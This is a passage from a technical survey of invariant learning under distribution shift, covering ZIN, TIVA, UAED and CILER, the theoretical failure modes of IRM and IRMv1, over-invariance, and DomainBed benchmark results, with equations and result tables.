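$$R_k(w \circ \Phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_k(z_i)\,\ell\big(w(\Phi(x_i)), y_i\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the representation and $w$ the classifier that all environments share. ZIN also gives each environment its own classifier $w_k$ and solves

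$$\min_{w, \Phi}\; \max_{\rho,\, w_1, \dots, w_K}\; R(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( R_k(w \circ \Phi) - R_k(w_k \circ \Phi) \big).$$

The sum is the invariance penalty described earlier, the amount by which separate classifiers would reduce the loss. The maximisation trains the separate classifiers and searches for the partition that gives them the largest advantage. The minimisation searches for a representation that gives them no advantage under any partition.

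Suppose the images in Coloured MNIST carry time stamps, with the first environment collected in the morning and the second in the afternoon. Under the usual process, colour's reliability changes from 80% in the morning to 90% in the afternoon, while no split by time changes the reliability of shape. Under the reversed process, shape's reliability changes from 80% to 70%. ZIN can reach the right answer in both cases because the time stamps contain information that the pooled inputs and outcomes lack.

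EIIL also searches for the partition with the largest penalty, but it can assign each example to any environment, including on the basis of whether the outcome matches a prediction. ZIN must give two examples with the same side variables the same assignment. This restriction is weaker when the side variables are very precise. An exact time stamp can identify a single image, and a large enough network could then sort the training images by their random errors. Lin and colleagues used a two-layer network with 32 hidden units, which probably limits such sorting.

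The full problem is hard to optimise, so the experiments used a simpler two-stage version. The first stage trains an ERM model while $\rho$ maximises a gradient penalty similar to IRMv1's. The second fixes the partition and trains the invariant predictor. This version still depends on the ERM model, because a spurious feature that the model hardly uses adds little to the penalty. But if the side variables are suitable, no partition based on them makes the invariant feature look unstable, so this version can't make the mistake that EIIL makes when ERM relies on that feature.

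### Which side variables qualify

A side variable has to meet the two requirements on a partition, preservation and exposure. Preservation holds if the side variable adds no information about the outcome once the invariant features are known.

The environments are a function of $Z$, so they cannot contain more information than $Z$ does. So if $Z$ adds no information to the invariant features, no partition built from $Z$ can add any.

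Time or place often qualifies because it can influence the background, lighting or equipment without directly influencing the outcome. In the time-stamp example, time and outcome are unrelated overall, but among red images a positive outcome is more likely in the afternoon than in the morning. This difference shows that colour is spurious.

Effects of the outcome don't qualify, and neither do causes missing from the inputs, like smoking in the earlier example. Both carry information about the outcome that the invariant features lack. A cause already among the inputs is harmless because it is one of the invariant features.

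One bad variable can undermine a set of good ones, because ZIN's search favours whatever produces the largest penalty. In Coloured MNIST, the correct environments give a penalty of 0.010 nats on colour. A variable that assigns 70% of positives and 30% of negatives to one environment gives a penalty of 0.043 nats on colour and 0.062 on shape. If both variables are available, the search therefore favours the bad one.

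Lin and colleagues recommend using as many variables as possible, provided that each meets the preservation condition and is related to some part of the process that generates the data. The data alone can't confirm that a variable meets the condition, because the condition refers to the invariant features, which are still unknown. The user therefore needs some causal knowledge, though less than they would need to name the spurious features.

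### ZIN on real data

The first test on real data was the house-price task from the section on HRM. It has 17 input variables, with houses built up to 1950 for training and newer ones for testing. Lin and colleagues normalised prices within each year of construction, which removed general price differences between old and new houses. ZIN used the year of construction as its side variable, while IRM and Group DRO used five ten-year segments defined by hand.

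| Method | Environments | Mean squared error, average | Mean squared error, worst test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 0.476 | 0.670 |
| IRM | ten-year segments | 0.446 | 0.682 |
| Group DRO | ten-year segments | 0.689 | 1.005 |
| EIIL | inferred from errors | 0.963 | 1.391 |
| HRM | inferred by clustering | 0.462 | 0.572 |
| ZIN | learned from year of construction | 0.334 | 0.482 |

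IRM and ZIN both used the year of construction, but in the worst case IRM did slightly worse than ERM and ZIN did much better. This suggests that the boundaries between the ten-year periods were in the wrong places, or that five environments were too many for the amount of data.

Adding the year to the data used by the other methods did not have the same effect. EIIL's worst-case error rose slightly, to 1.420. HRM's average error fell to 0.422, but its worst-case error rose to 0.587. (Lin and colleagues describe both methods as doing worse with the extra variable, which is not true of HRM's average.)

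The second task was to recognise smiling faces in CelebA, with data chosen so that most of the women were smiling and most of the men were not. ZIN had no access to the gender labels. Its side variables came from seven other annotations: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby.

| Method | Average test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
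| ERM | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| EIIL | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| ZIN, one side variable | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN, four side variables | 75.2% | 63.5% |
| ZIN, seven side variables | 76.3% | 67.3% |
| Group DRO with gender labels | 74.3% | 58.1% |
| IRM with gender labels | 78.4% | 75.0% |

Using one side variable made no difference, while using seven closed about 70% of the gap between ERM and IRM with gender labels in the worst case. But the choice of variables is open to question, because smiling lifts the cheeks and annotators may therefore mark high cheekbones more often on smiling faces. The annotation would then be an effect of the outcome, which the paper's own rule excludes.

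The third task was to classify land cover, such as grassland, from satellite measurements over time. The models were trained on locations outside Africa and tested on locations in Africa. ERM reached 58.3%, and giving it climate variables as extra inputs lowered this to 54.8%. ZIN reached 62.5% with climate as the side variable and 66.1% with latitude and longitude. EIIL reached 64.8% without side variables.

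Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between climate and location to the preservation condition, since climate helps determine what grows in a place and so contains information about the outcome. But location largely determines climate, so if the satellite measurements don't fully capture the effect of climate, location should break the condition too. The result therefore fits the theory only loosely. All the robust methods were also less accurate than ERM outside Africa, where ERM scored 75.9% and ZIN about 72%.

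### When a learned partition beats the true one

In all six simulation settings with two true environments that differed in time, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 0.1 to 0.6 points lower than that of IRM with the correct labels. But with four environments that differed in location, ZIN did better than IRM every time.

| Reliability of the spurious feature in the four environments | IRM with true labels | ZIN |
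|---|---|---|
| 99.9%, 99.9%, 70%, 70% | 71.3% | 78.0% |
| 99.9%, 99.9%, 80%, 80% | 70.0% | 77.3% |
| 99.9%, 90%, 80%, 70% | 73.3% | 77.5% |

The table gives worst-case accuracy when the invariant feature agrees with the outcome 80% of the time. In the first two rows, each environment has a duplicate, as in the earlier example of merging. This duplication can't fully explain ZIN's lead, because ZIN also led in the last row, where all four environments differ. ZIN used two environments by default, so each contained about twice as much data as a true one. Larger environments give less noisy penalties, which may explain part of its lead.

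### Computing side information from the data

When a dataset records no useful side variable, it may be possible to compute one. *Leveraging Invariant Principle for Heterophilic Graph Structure Distribution Shifts* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks in which linked nodes often belong to different classes. If the training nodes have more neighbours of their own class than the test nodes do, a model that learns to copy the neighbours' class fails on the test nodes. The share of same-class neighbours is unknown during training because many neighbours have no class label. Yang and colleagues estimate it by the average similarity between a node and its neighbours, and use the estimate as the side variable in ZIN's objective.

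On six datasets with two kinds of network, the method raised overall test accuracy by 0.7 to 4.3 points over ERM. The results depended somewhat on how similarity was measured. On one dataset, accuracy ranged from 39.0% with a simple comparison of the nodes' own features to 40.9% with a measure based on the similarity of their neighbours. The method assumes that the estimated similarity adds no information about a node's class once the invariant features are known. This is harder to justify than for a time stamp, because the similarity is estimated from the same features that the model uses for prediction.

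*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIVA, a method that automatically searches the inputs for side information. It looks for parts of the input that are statistically independent of the outcome and builds the environments from them. Unlike the condition for ZIN, this independence can be checked without knowing the invariant features.

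The argument relies on *faithfulness*, a standard assumption that variables connected in the causal graph do not look independent by coincidence. Under this assumption, a variable that is independent of the outcome can't be one of its effects. Variables that are not effects of the outcome add no information about it once its direct causes are known, so the preservation condition holds. The guarantee also requires the independent variables to expose every spurious feature.

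Faithfulness is plausible for separate measured variables but less plausible for functions that a network can learn. In Coloured MNIST, whether shape and colour agree is independent of the outcome, because they agree in 67.5% of positives and 67.5% of negatives. Yet using this agreement as the environment gives the following result.

| Environment | Shape agrees with outcome | Colour agrees with outcome |
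|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour agree | 94% | 94% |
| Shape and colour disagree | 35% | 65% |

Both features now look unstable, and shape looks worse than colour. A network trained to extract information that is independent of the outcome could learn this function.

Tan and colleagues tested two versions of TIVA and compared both with the published results for ZIN. One version selects individual input variables that barely help predict the outcome. The other learns a representation from which a second network can't predict the outcome.

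| Method | Smiling faces, worst accuracy | House prices, worst error | Land cover, accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.6% | 0.670 | 58.3% |
| ZIN | 67.3% | 0.482 | 66.1% |
| TIVA, selected variables | 45.7% | 0.429 | 68.3% |
| TIVA, learned representation | 60.3% | 0.427 | 68.3% |

TIVA beat ZIN on two of the three tasks without having the variables specified in advance. In the land-cover test, however, its ordinary inputs included latitude and longitude, so the side information was available but not labelled as such. On the face images, where no such variables were available, TIVA's selection version did worse than ERM. In the hardest time-based simulation, both versions of TIVA had worst-case accuracies of about 35%, compared with 65% for ZIN.

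### Creating environments with known transformations

Side information can also take the form of knowledge about what may change. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, start from a family of transformations $T_\gamma$, such as rotating an image by an angle $\gamma$ or recolouring digits so that colour disagrees with the outcome at rate $\gamma$. Each value of $\gamma$ creates an environment. Their method, UAED, learns a probability distribution $\Pi_\phi$ over these values together with the predictor $f_\theta$:

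$$\min_{\theta, \phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\gamma \sim \Pi_\phi}\left[R^{e(\gamma)}(\theta)\right] + \eta\,\mathcal{P}(\theta; \Pi_\phi) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\Pi_\phi \,\|\, \Pi_0).$$

The first term is the average loss over the created environments. The second is the penalty of an existing method, such as IRM, and the third keeps the distribution close to a fixed starting distribution $\Pi_0$. The table shows worst-case accuracy, which for Waterbirds means worst-group accuracy.

 

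| Dataset | Method | Fixed environments | Learned distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | IRM | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| Rotated MNIST | IRM | 65.8% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, smaller network | Group DRO | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Waterbirds, smaller network | REx | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Waterbirds, smaller network | CORAL | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Waterbirds, larger network | Group DRO | 86.0% | 87.8% |

REx penalises differences in loss between environments. The 86.0% for Group DRO comes from an earlier publication, so the experimental conditions may differ.

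The gain was largest on rotated digits because UAED's training data included every test condition. UAED learned a nearly uniform distribution over all five test angles, while ordinary IRM trained only on images at 0° and 90°.

On Coloured MNIST, the learned distribution had an average $\gamma$ of about 0.35, so colour agreed with the outcome in about 65% of the training images. Shape agrees in 75%, so even ERM would be most accurate on such data if it followed shape. IRM reached almost the same accuracy, 72.2%, when Matymov and colleagues chose environments with $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.8$ by hand. Colour is uninformative on average across those two environments, so the improvement may come more from the new mix of data than from the invariance penalty.

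The starting distribution also matters. The objective minimises the loss over $\phi$ as well as $\theta$, so it favours easy environments where colour is reliable. Without the third term, the average $\gamma$ fell to 0.20 and accuracy to 67.5%.

Matymov and colleagues prove that if the loss lies between 0 and 1, moving from $\Pi_\phi$ to another distribution $G$ over the same transformations raises the average loss by at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, \Pi_\phi)/2}$. The bound is useful when the two distributions are similar. It gives no guarantee for the Coloured MNIST test, where $\gamma$ is always 0.9, because the divergence of a single-value distribution from a continuous one is infinite.

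UAED's main assumption is that the family of transformations includes the changes that will occur and preserves the relation between the invariant features and the outcome. For example, writing a function that recolours a digit without altering its shape requires already having decided that colour is the spurious feature. The Waterbirds experiments also needed group labels, because they used worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop training.

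### Conditions for recommendation systems

Research on recommendation systems, which predict what a user will choose next, has reached a similar conclusion. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, divide a user's preferences into a stable part and a part that depends on a hidden environment, such as whether it is a weekday. They prove that records of past choices alone don't determine this division, because two models can predict exactly the same choices but divide the preferences differently.

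The CILER method uses observed facts about the user as side information. Unlike IRM, it keeps preferences that vary between environments, because a preference that changes at weekends still helps predict what someone will order on a Saturday. CILER estimates how likely each hidden environment is for a given user and averages its predictions over those environments.

Wang and colleagues prove that their model can recover the varying preferences, up to their order and the scale on which each is measured, under three conditions:

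1. The user information has to shift the hidden environment in enough different ways. If the environment has $k$ independent components and each needs $m$ parameters, the data must include at least $mk+1$ suitably different user contexts. With three Gaussian components, each with its own mean and variance, that makes seven.
2. The model has to be of the right form. This includes the type of distribution for the environment, the maximum degree of the polynomials that describe how preferences affect one another, and the causal order of those preferences.
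3. Different preferences have to produce different scores for the items, and it must be possible to recover those scores from the observed choices.

Applying the recovered model to new data requires a fourth condition. Only the mix of users may change, and every kind of user in the new data must already occur in the training data.

The first condition here sets how much the side variable must change, unlike ZIN's condition, which limits what that variable may reveal about the outcome. The second condition here is the most demanding, since a user would rarely know the causal order of hidden preferences in advance.

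CILER ranked first on all 12 measures of performance under changed conditions, across one synthetic and two real datasets, with relative gains of 2.7% to 25.6% over the best competing method. Removing either the link between user information and environment or the polynomial structure lowered every measure. On the real datasets, these results measure only recommendation quality, because the true division between stable and varying preferences is unknown.

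## Why correct labels may still not be enough

Some failures of invariant learning don't come from the labels, because they remain even when every example has the right environment label. The training data may contain too few environments, or environments that are too similar, and the invariance penalty may lead the model to keep or discard the wrong features.

### How many environments a linear model needs

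Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse a model in which the outcome $y$ is 1 or −1 and determines the averages of two sets of Gaussian features, invariant ones $z_c$ and spurious ones $z_e$:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The values $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same everywhere, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ change between environments. The learner sees $z_c$ and $z_e$ only through the input $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, from which it could in principle recover both. It has unlimited data and correct labels.

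Let $M$ be the number of training environments and $d_e$ the number of spurious dimensions. Suppose that $f$ and the learned representation are linear. If $M > d_e$, then apart from coincidences, every useful solution that meets IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features. If $M \le d_e$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some solution meets the constraint, uses spurious features and has lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so minimizing IRM's objective gives the wrong solution.

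For example, suppose both outcomes are equally common and two spurious features each have variance 1. When $y = 1$, their averages are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. Each feature's relation to the outcome changes between environments, but in both environments their sum $s$ has an average of 3 when $y = 1$, and the log-odds of the outcome given $s$ are $3s$. The sum therefore passes IRM's test. Now add one invariant feature with an average of 1 and a variance of 1.

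| Predictor | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy in a new environment with averages −2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Sum of the spurious features only | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Both | 99.0% | 6.8% |

The second row illustrates a stronger result from Rosenfeld and colleagues. When $M \le d_e$, a predictor that uses no invariant features can meet the constraint and still make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor. This happens when the spurious combination that meets the constraint is a stronger signal than all the invariant features together.

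A third environment would show that the sum is not invariant, unless its averages also added up to 3. In general, a combination with weights $p$ passes the invariance test if $p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2 c$ in every environment, with the same $c$ each time. With $M$ environments, this gives $M$ equations in $d_e + 1$ unknowns, the weights and $c$, so a nonzero solution always exists whenever $M \le d_e$. A copy of an existing environment adds no new equation.

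Coloured MNIST has one spurious dimension and two training environments, so it meets the requirement. Five training hospitals would cover at most four spurious dimensions. Scanners, stains and patient groups could easily differ in more ways than that, and in practice nobody knows the number of spurious dimensions, $d_e$.

The required number of environments is specific to the linear setting. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves that almost any two environments are enough for full IRM if the inputs take finitely many values and the probabilities vary very regularly with the environment (as analytic functions). The two results are compatible because finitely many inputs allow only finitely many essentially different representations, whereas continuous features can combine in infinitely many ways, one of which may look stable by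 chance. Without the regularity assumption, even infinitely many training environments can fail to reveal a change that occurs in other environments.

### Behaviour far from the training environments

For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant on the training data but isn't. In the space of spurious features, they draw a ball around the centre of each group of training examples, large enough to contain nearly all of the group. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls and uses all the features outside them, as ERM would.

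With 100 spurious dimensions of variance 1, balls of radius 14 would miss fewer than four training examples in a million. The IRMv1 penalty is almost zero because the predictor matches the correct one on almost all the training data. But in an environment whose centres lie far from all the balls, nearly every example falls outside them, and the predictor behaves like one trained with ERM. If the spurious relationship is also reversed strongly enough in that environment, the predictor gets about 97.5% of the examples wrong.

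This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can identify which environment an example came from. In Coloured MNIST, red and green digits occur in every environment, so there is no region outside the training environments for the predictor to exploit. Camera traps share few backgrounds, so they are closer to the case where the construction works. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that training environments dense enough to rule out such a predictor would let ERM generalise just as well.

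### What IRMv1 does not check

Unlike full IRM, IRMv1 checks only the overall scale of the predictions. Kamath and colleagues show that this difference can matter even in a two-feature version of Coloured MNIST.

Shape, colour and outcome each take the value 1 or −1. Shape differs from the outcome in 10% of images in every environment. Colour differs from the outcome in 20% of images in the first training environment, 25% in the second and 90% at test. The loss is half the squared error. The table gives predictions for images with a positive shape, and the signs reverse for a negative shape.

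| Method | Prediction, colour positive | Prediction, colour negative | Loss, training 1 | Loss, training 2 | Loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, unlimited $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but their predictor's values give 0.30.) IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and a larger $\lambda$ increases that reliance. All three predictors still use shape to choose between the two outcomes, so their accuracy is 90% everywhere, but their confidence suffers.

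Full IRM rejects the last predictor because the average outcome for each of its predictions differs between environments. Among images with a positive shape and negative colour, the average outcome is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second, but the prediction is 0.29. Scaling all the predictions up would reduce that error, but it would increase the error on images where shape and colour agree, because the predictions for those images are already slightly too high. The two effects cancel exactly, so the gradient is zero.

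More environments don't help. Let $a$ be the prediction when both features are positive and $b$ the prediction when only shape is. If colour disagrees with the outcome at rate $\beta$, the gradient is zero when

$$a^2(0.9 - 0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1 + 0.8\beta) = a(0.9 - \beta) + b(\beta - 0.1).$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a pair $(a, b)$ that satisfies the equation for two values of $\beta$ satisfies it for every value. There are four such pairs: (0, 0), (0.80, 0.80), (0.96, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.96). With unlimited $\lambda$, IRMv1 selects the pair with the lowest training loss, which is (0.96, 0.29) as long as colour disagrees with the outcome in less than about 29% of training images on average.

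By the same algebra, the two extra solutions exist only if shape disagrees with the outcome in less than about 15% of images. The usual Coloured MNIST avoids the problem because its rate is 25%. In networks trained on real digit images with the problematic rates, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM. Its disadvantage was therefore smaller than in theory, but it still gained nothing from the environment labels. The failure was clearer in a network that processed digit and colour separately.

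### When invariance picks the wrong predictor

Even full IRM can select a poor predictor from several invariant ones. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features. Either feature alone predicts the outcome in the same way in every environment, but the two combined do not. The second feature is sometimes zero and then carries no information. If it is zero less often than the first feature in the training environments, IRM selects it, even though the first feature would predict better in a test environment where the second is nearly always zero. A comparable case would be a marking that is visible in most training photographs but hidden in most test photographs.

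An invariant predictor may also be the wrong goal. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, prove that a predictor based on an invariant feature has the lowest worst-case risk under the *controllability condition*. The condition requires every possible environment to have a modified version, also possible, in which the rest of the input doesn't improve prediction once the invariant feature is known. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the modified version could be a studio with the same light and a blank background. If the model will only be used on animals in their natural habitats, no such environment exists. The background then always helps, and a predictor that ignores it is less accurate with no benefit in return.

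### Environments that are too alike

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* bounds the IRMv1 penalty. If the training losses of all the environments add up to at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. A low training loss therefore guarantees a low penalty, whichever features the network uses. The network can reach a low loss by memorising the training data or, when the environments are similar, by using the same spurious features in all of them.

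The paper's simulation has an outcome with five causes and five effects. Its two training environments differ in a scale $e$, which sets the spread of the causes and the noise in the effects. The correct weights are 1 for each cause and 0 for each effect. The table gives the mean squared error in the weights IRMv1 learned.

| Scale $e$ in the two environments | Error in the weights of causes | Error in the weights of effects |
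|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 |

In the last row, IRMv1 did worse than setting all the weights of the causes to zero, which would give an error of 1. Similarity probably explains only part of the errors, because IRMv1 imposes one equation per environment, and two equations can't determine ten weights. The errors in the first row also varied widely between runs.

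A training penalty near zero is weak evidence of invariance. On Coloured MNIST, the penalty fell close to zero over the last 50 passes through the data, but test accuracy was only 64.7%. Accuracy rose to 68.1% with a modified penalty that squares the gradient for each example before averaging and also penalises differences between environments.

### Whether a larger shift is enough

If similar environments are a problem, very different ones should help. Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that a large enough shift between training environments brings even ERM close to an invariant predictor. They compared two versions of Coloured MNIST, both with the usual test environment.

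| Colour agrees with outcome in training | Average agreement | ERM, test accuracy | IRM, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 85% | 28.3% | 15.2% |
| 90% and 50% | 70% | 49.5% | 57.4% |

Both methods improved, but widening the gap also lowered colour's average agreement with the outcome from 85% to 70%. That is below shape's 75%, so the most accurate rule for the pooled data now follows shape. If colour instead agreed with the outcome in 100% of images in one environment and 70% in the other, the gap would be three times the usual one, but the average would still be 85%. ERM would train on the same pooled data as with the usual gap and learn the same predictor, so a wider gap alone does not help it.

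It does help IRMv1. By the earlier formula for the penalty, tripling the gap would lower the $\lambda$ at which shape beats colour from about 19 to about 2. (IRM's 15.2% in the narrow version is far below its usual result, probably because Zheng and Teng used only about 3,000 images per environment and did not tune the settings.)

Their regression example, a variant of the cause-and-effect example of Arjovsky and colleagues, shows more directly when ERM does well. The noise in the outcome has variance $b$, and the noise in the effect, $z_2$, has an average variance of $\bar c$ across environments. ERM on the pooled data gives the effect a weight of

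$$\frac{b}{b + \bar c}.$$

With $b = 1$, ERM's weight on the spurious feature $z_2$ is 0.33 if the feature's noise variances are 1, 2 and 3, and 0.06 if they run from 1 to 30. ERM approaches the invariant predictor because the spurious feature becomes noisier on average, so thirty identical environments with the same average variance would give the same weight. Zheng and Teng also prove that ERM finds the invariant predictor in a linear setting, but this result can hold only if the inputs include no effects like $z_2$. Their more general theorems don't establish the claim about shift, because the proofs use a lower bound on the error as if it were an upper bound.

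### How much data each environment needs

The results for IRM so far mostly assume unlimited data. With finite data, exact invariance usually disappears. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which shape disagrees with the outcome 25% of the time. When they changed the rates slightly, to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar changes for colour, the only predictor that satisfied IRMv1's condition exactly was the constant zero. A very large $\lambda$ therefore pushes the learner towards this zero predictor, so $\lambda$ should grow only as the dataset does.

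In the usual Coloured MNIST, the true gradient of the shape predictor is zero, but its estimate from $n$ images has a variance of about $0.23/n$, so the expected penalty on shape is also about $0.23/n$. With 30 images per environment, this is about 0.0075, as large as the true penalty on colour. The estimated penalty on colour also includes noise, so shape still has the lower penalty on average, but the noise now penalises the use of either feature. Adding more environments of 30 images does not reduce this noise penalty, because the squared gradients are all positive and don't cancel. This problem most affects datasets with thousands of small environments, such as those that treat each reviewer as an environment.

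*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) also derives a minimum number of examples per environment, which falls as the number of environments grows, but only down to a fixed floor. The conclusion is plausible, but the proof is unsound because it assumes that one model fitted to all the environments has an average training loss no higher than separate models fitted to each, when the opposite is true. The bound also concerns ERM rather than invariance, as does the companion paper *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), which studies regularised training with little data.

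### Discarding features that are invariant

A strong penalty can remove useful features along with the spurious ones. *DivIL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this *over-invariance*. It defines a learner as over-invariant if it keeps only some of the invariant features, and these predict as well as the full set in training but not at test. For example, a model might recognise dogs by their ears alone, because the ears are visible in every training photograph.

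In one experiment on Coloured MNIST, models were trained on coloured digits and tested on grey ones, which have no misleading colour cue. The results suggest that IRM loses some information about shape.

| Method | Coloured test digits | Grey test digits |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.2% | 70.7% |
| IRM | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| IRM with DivIL | 66.4% | 67.0% |

The ERM network had learned the shapes slightly better than the IRM network, but colour overrode shape in its predictions. DivIL adds a second training objective that keeps the features of different images distinct, so that the network loses fewer details. The gains here are smaller than the variation between runs, so they don't show that DivIL recovers what IRM lost.

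Whether a penalty can remove a spurious feature without harming an invariant one depends partly on its mathematical form. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study this with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe abrupt changes such as a magnet losing its magnetism when heated. In their simplest model, a feature's influence on the prediction is a product $w\theta$ of two weights. A penalty on $(w\theta)^2$ only shrinks the influence and never quite removes it, which is also how IRMv1 treated colour in the earlier calculation. A penalty on $w^2$ removes the feature completely once its strength reaches

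$$\lambda_c = \frac{a^2/\mu - \mu}{\gamma},$$

where $a$ is the average product of the feature and the outcome, $\mu$ is the strength of ordinary weight decay and $\gamma$ measures how much the feature's behaviour varies between environments.

A good setting exists only if the spurious feature disappears before the invariant one. In Coloured MNIST, $a$ is 0.7 for colour and 0.5 for shape. With $\mu = 0.1$, shape outlasts colour only if its $\gamma$ is less than half of colour's. A perfectly invariant feature has $\gamma = 0$ and survives any penalty, but a real one may vary a little between hospitals, and if it is also weak, it can vanish before the spurious feature. The formula is exact only for this simple model. The researchers also point out that a few training environments don't determine the true sensitivities uniquely.

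### Telling the causes apart

The table lists symptoms roughly in the order they are worth checking. "Held-out examples" are examples from the training environments that were not used for training, as opposed to a whole environment left out of training.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| An ERM model's penalty is no larger than with shuffled labels | Uninformative labels, or too little data | Find out how the labels arose; collect more data |
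| A model restricted to a trusted feature has a clear penalty | Labels that depend on the outcome, or a real change in the invariant relationship | Compare outcome shares and how common the feature is for each outcome |
| The penalty is low on held-out examples but high in an environment left out of training | Too few environments, or environments that are too alike | Add environments that differ in a new way |
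| The penalty is near zero in training but not on held-out examples | A network that fits its training data too closely | Regularise or use a smaller network |
| The held-out penalty is near zero, but the same prediction goes with different average outcomes in different environments | IRMv1's single scaling factor | Use a penalty that fits a separate classifier in each environment |
| Predictions approach a constant as $\lambda$ rises | A penalty too strong for the amount of data | Lower $\lambda$ or merge small environments that are alike |
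| With the suspect feature removed from the test inputs, accuracy is lower than ERM's | Over-invariance | Lower $\lambda$ or change the penalty |

If you can edit the inputs, swapping the suspect feature is a useful extra test. Zheng and Teng swapped red and green in their test images and measured how much accuracy changed. If the change grows as $\lambda$ rises even though the labels pass the first two checks, the penalty may be the problem.

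You can also plant a spurious feature, such as a coloured border that matches the outcome in 90% of images in one environment and 80% in another. The labels are then correct for the border by construction. If the labels have passed the first two checks and the learner still relies on the border, the penalty or the amount of data is probably the problem. If the learner ignores the border but fails in a new environment, the training environments probably don't expose the feature that changed.

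## What experiments show about when invariant learning beats ordinary training

On standard image benchmarks, IRM performs about the same as ERM or slightly worse. But IRM can outperform ERM by more than 50 points on data built so that a shortcut's correlation with the label varies in strength between training environments and reverses at test.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had claimed that dozens of methods generalise better than ERM, but each paper used its own datasets, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced a testbed called DomainBed to compare them on equal terms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran 14 methods on seven image datasets, holding out each environment in turn as the test set. For each test environment, they tried 20 random draws of each method's settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training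 58,000 models in total.

They used three different rules to choose among the 20 draws. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets, then accuracy on Coloured MNIST alone. CORAL had the highest average of all the methods under each rule.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | CORAL | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 66.6% | 65.4% | 67.5% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
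| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.2% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Examples from the test environment | 68.7% | 66.9% | 69.2% | 57.8% | 67.7% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. Their conclusion that no method beat ERM by more than one point is not quite right, since CORAL led by 1.8 points under the second rule. Replacing ResNet-18 with a larger network, ResNet-50, raised ERM's accuracy by about five points on average over the five datasets of real images, far more than any other method gained over ERM.

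The experimental design partly explains the tie. Most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings, such as a penalty weight near zero. Selecting settings on held-out examples from the training environments tends to favour these, because a shortcut still works on those examples.

On Coloured MNIST, the scores average over three test environments, and colour is misleading only in the reversed one. When the reversed environment is in the training data, colour agrees with the outcome in only 45% or 50% of the pooled images, so it is of little use to ERM. ERM should therefore score about 75% on the other two test environments and 10% on the reversed one, an average of 53%, which is close to the 51.5% in the table. IRM had a clear lead only when settings were chosen using data from the test environment.

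The other environments were not chosen to expose shortcuts. They are visual styles in PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, four existing photograph collections in VLCS, four camera-trap locations in Terra Incognita, and six rotation angles in Rotated MNIST. If every class appears in every style in similar proportions, style carries no information about the class, so an invariance penalty has no style shortcut to remove. The earlier measurements of diversity and correlation shift also suggest this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why a network trained on photographs should be able to classify cartoons at all.

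### Later benchmark runs

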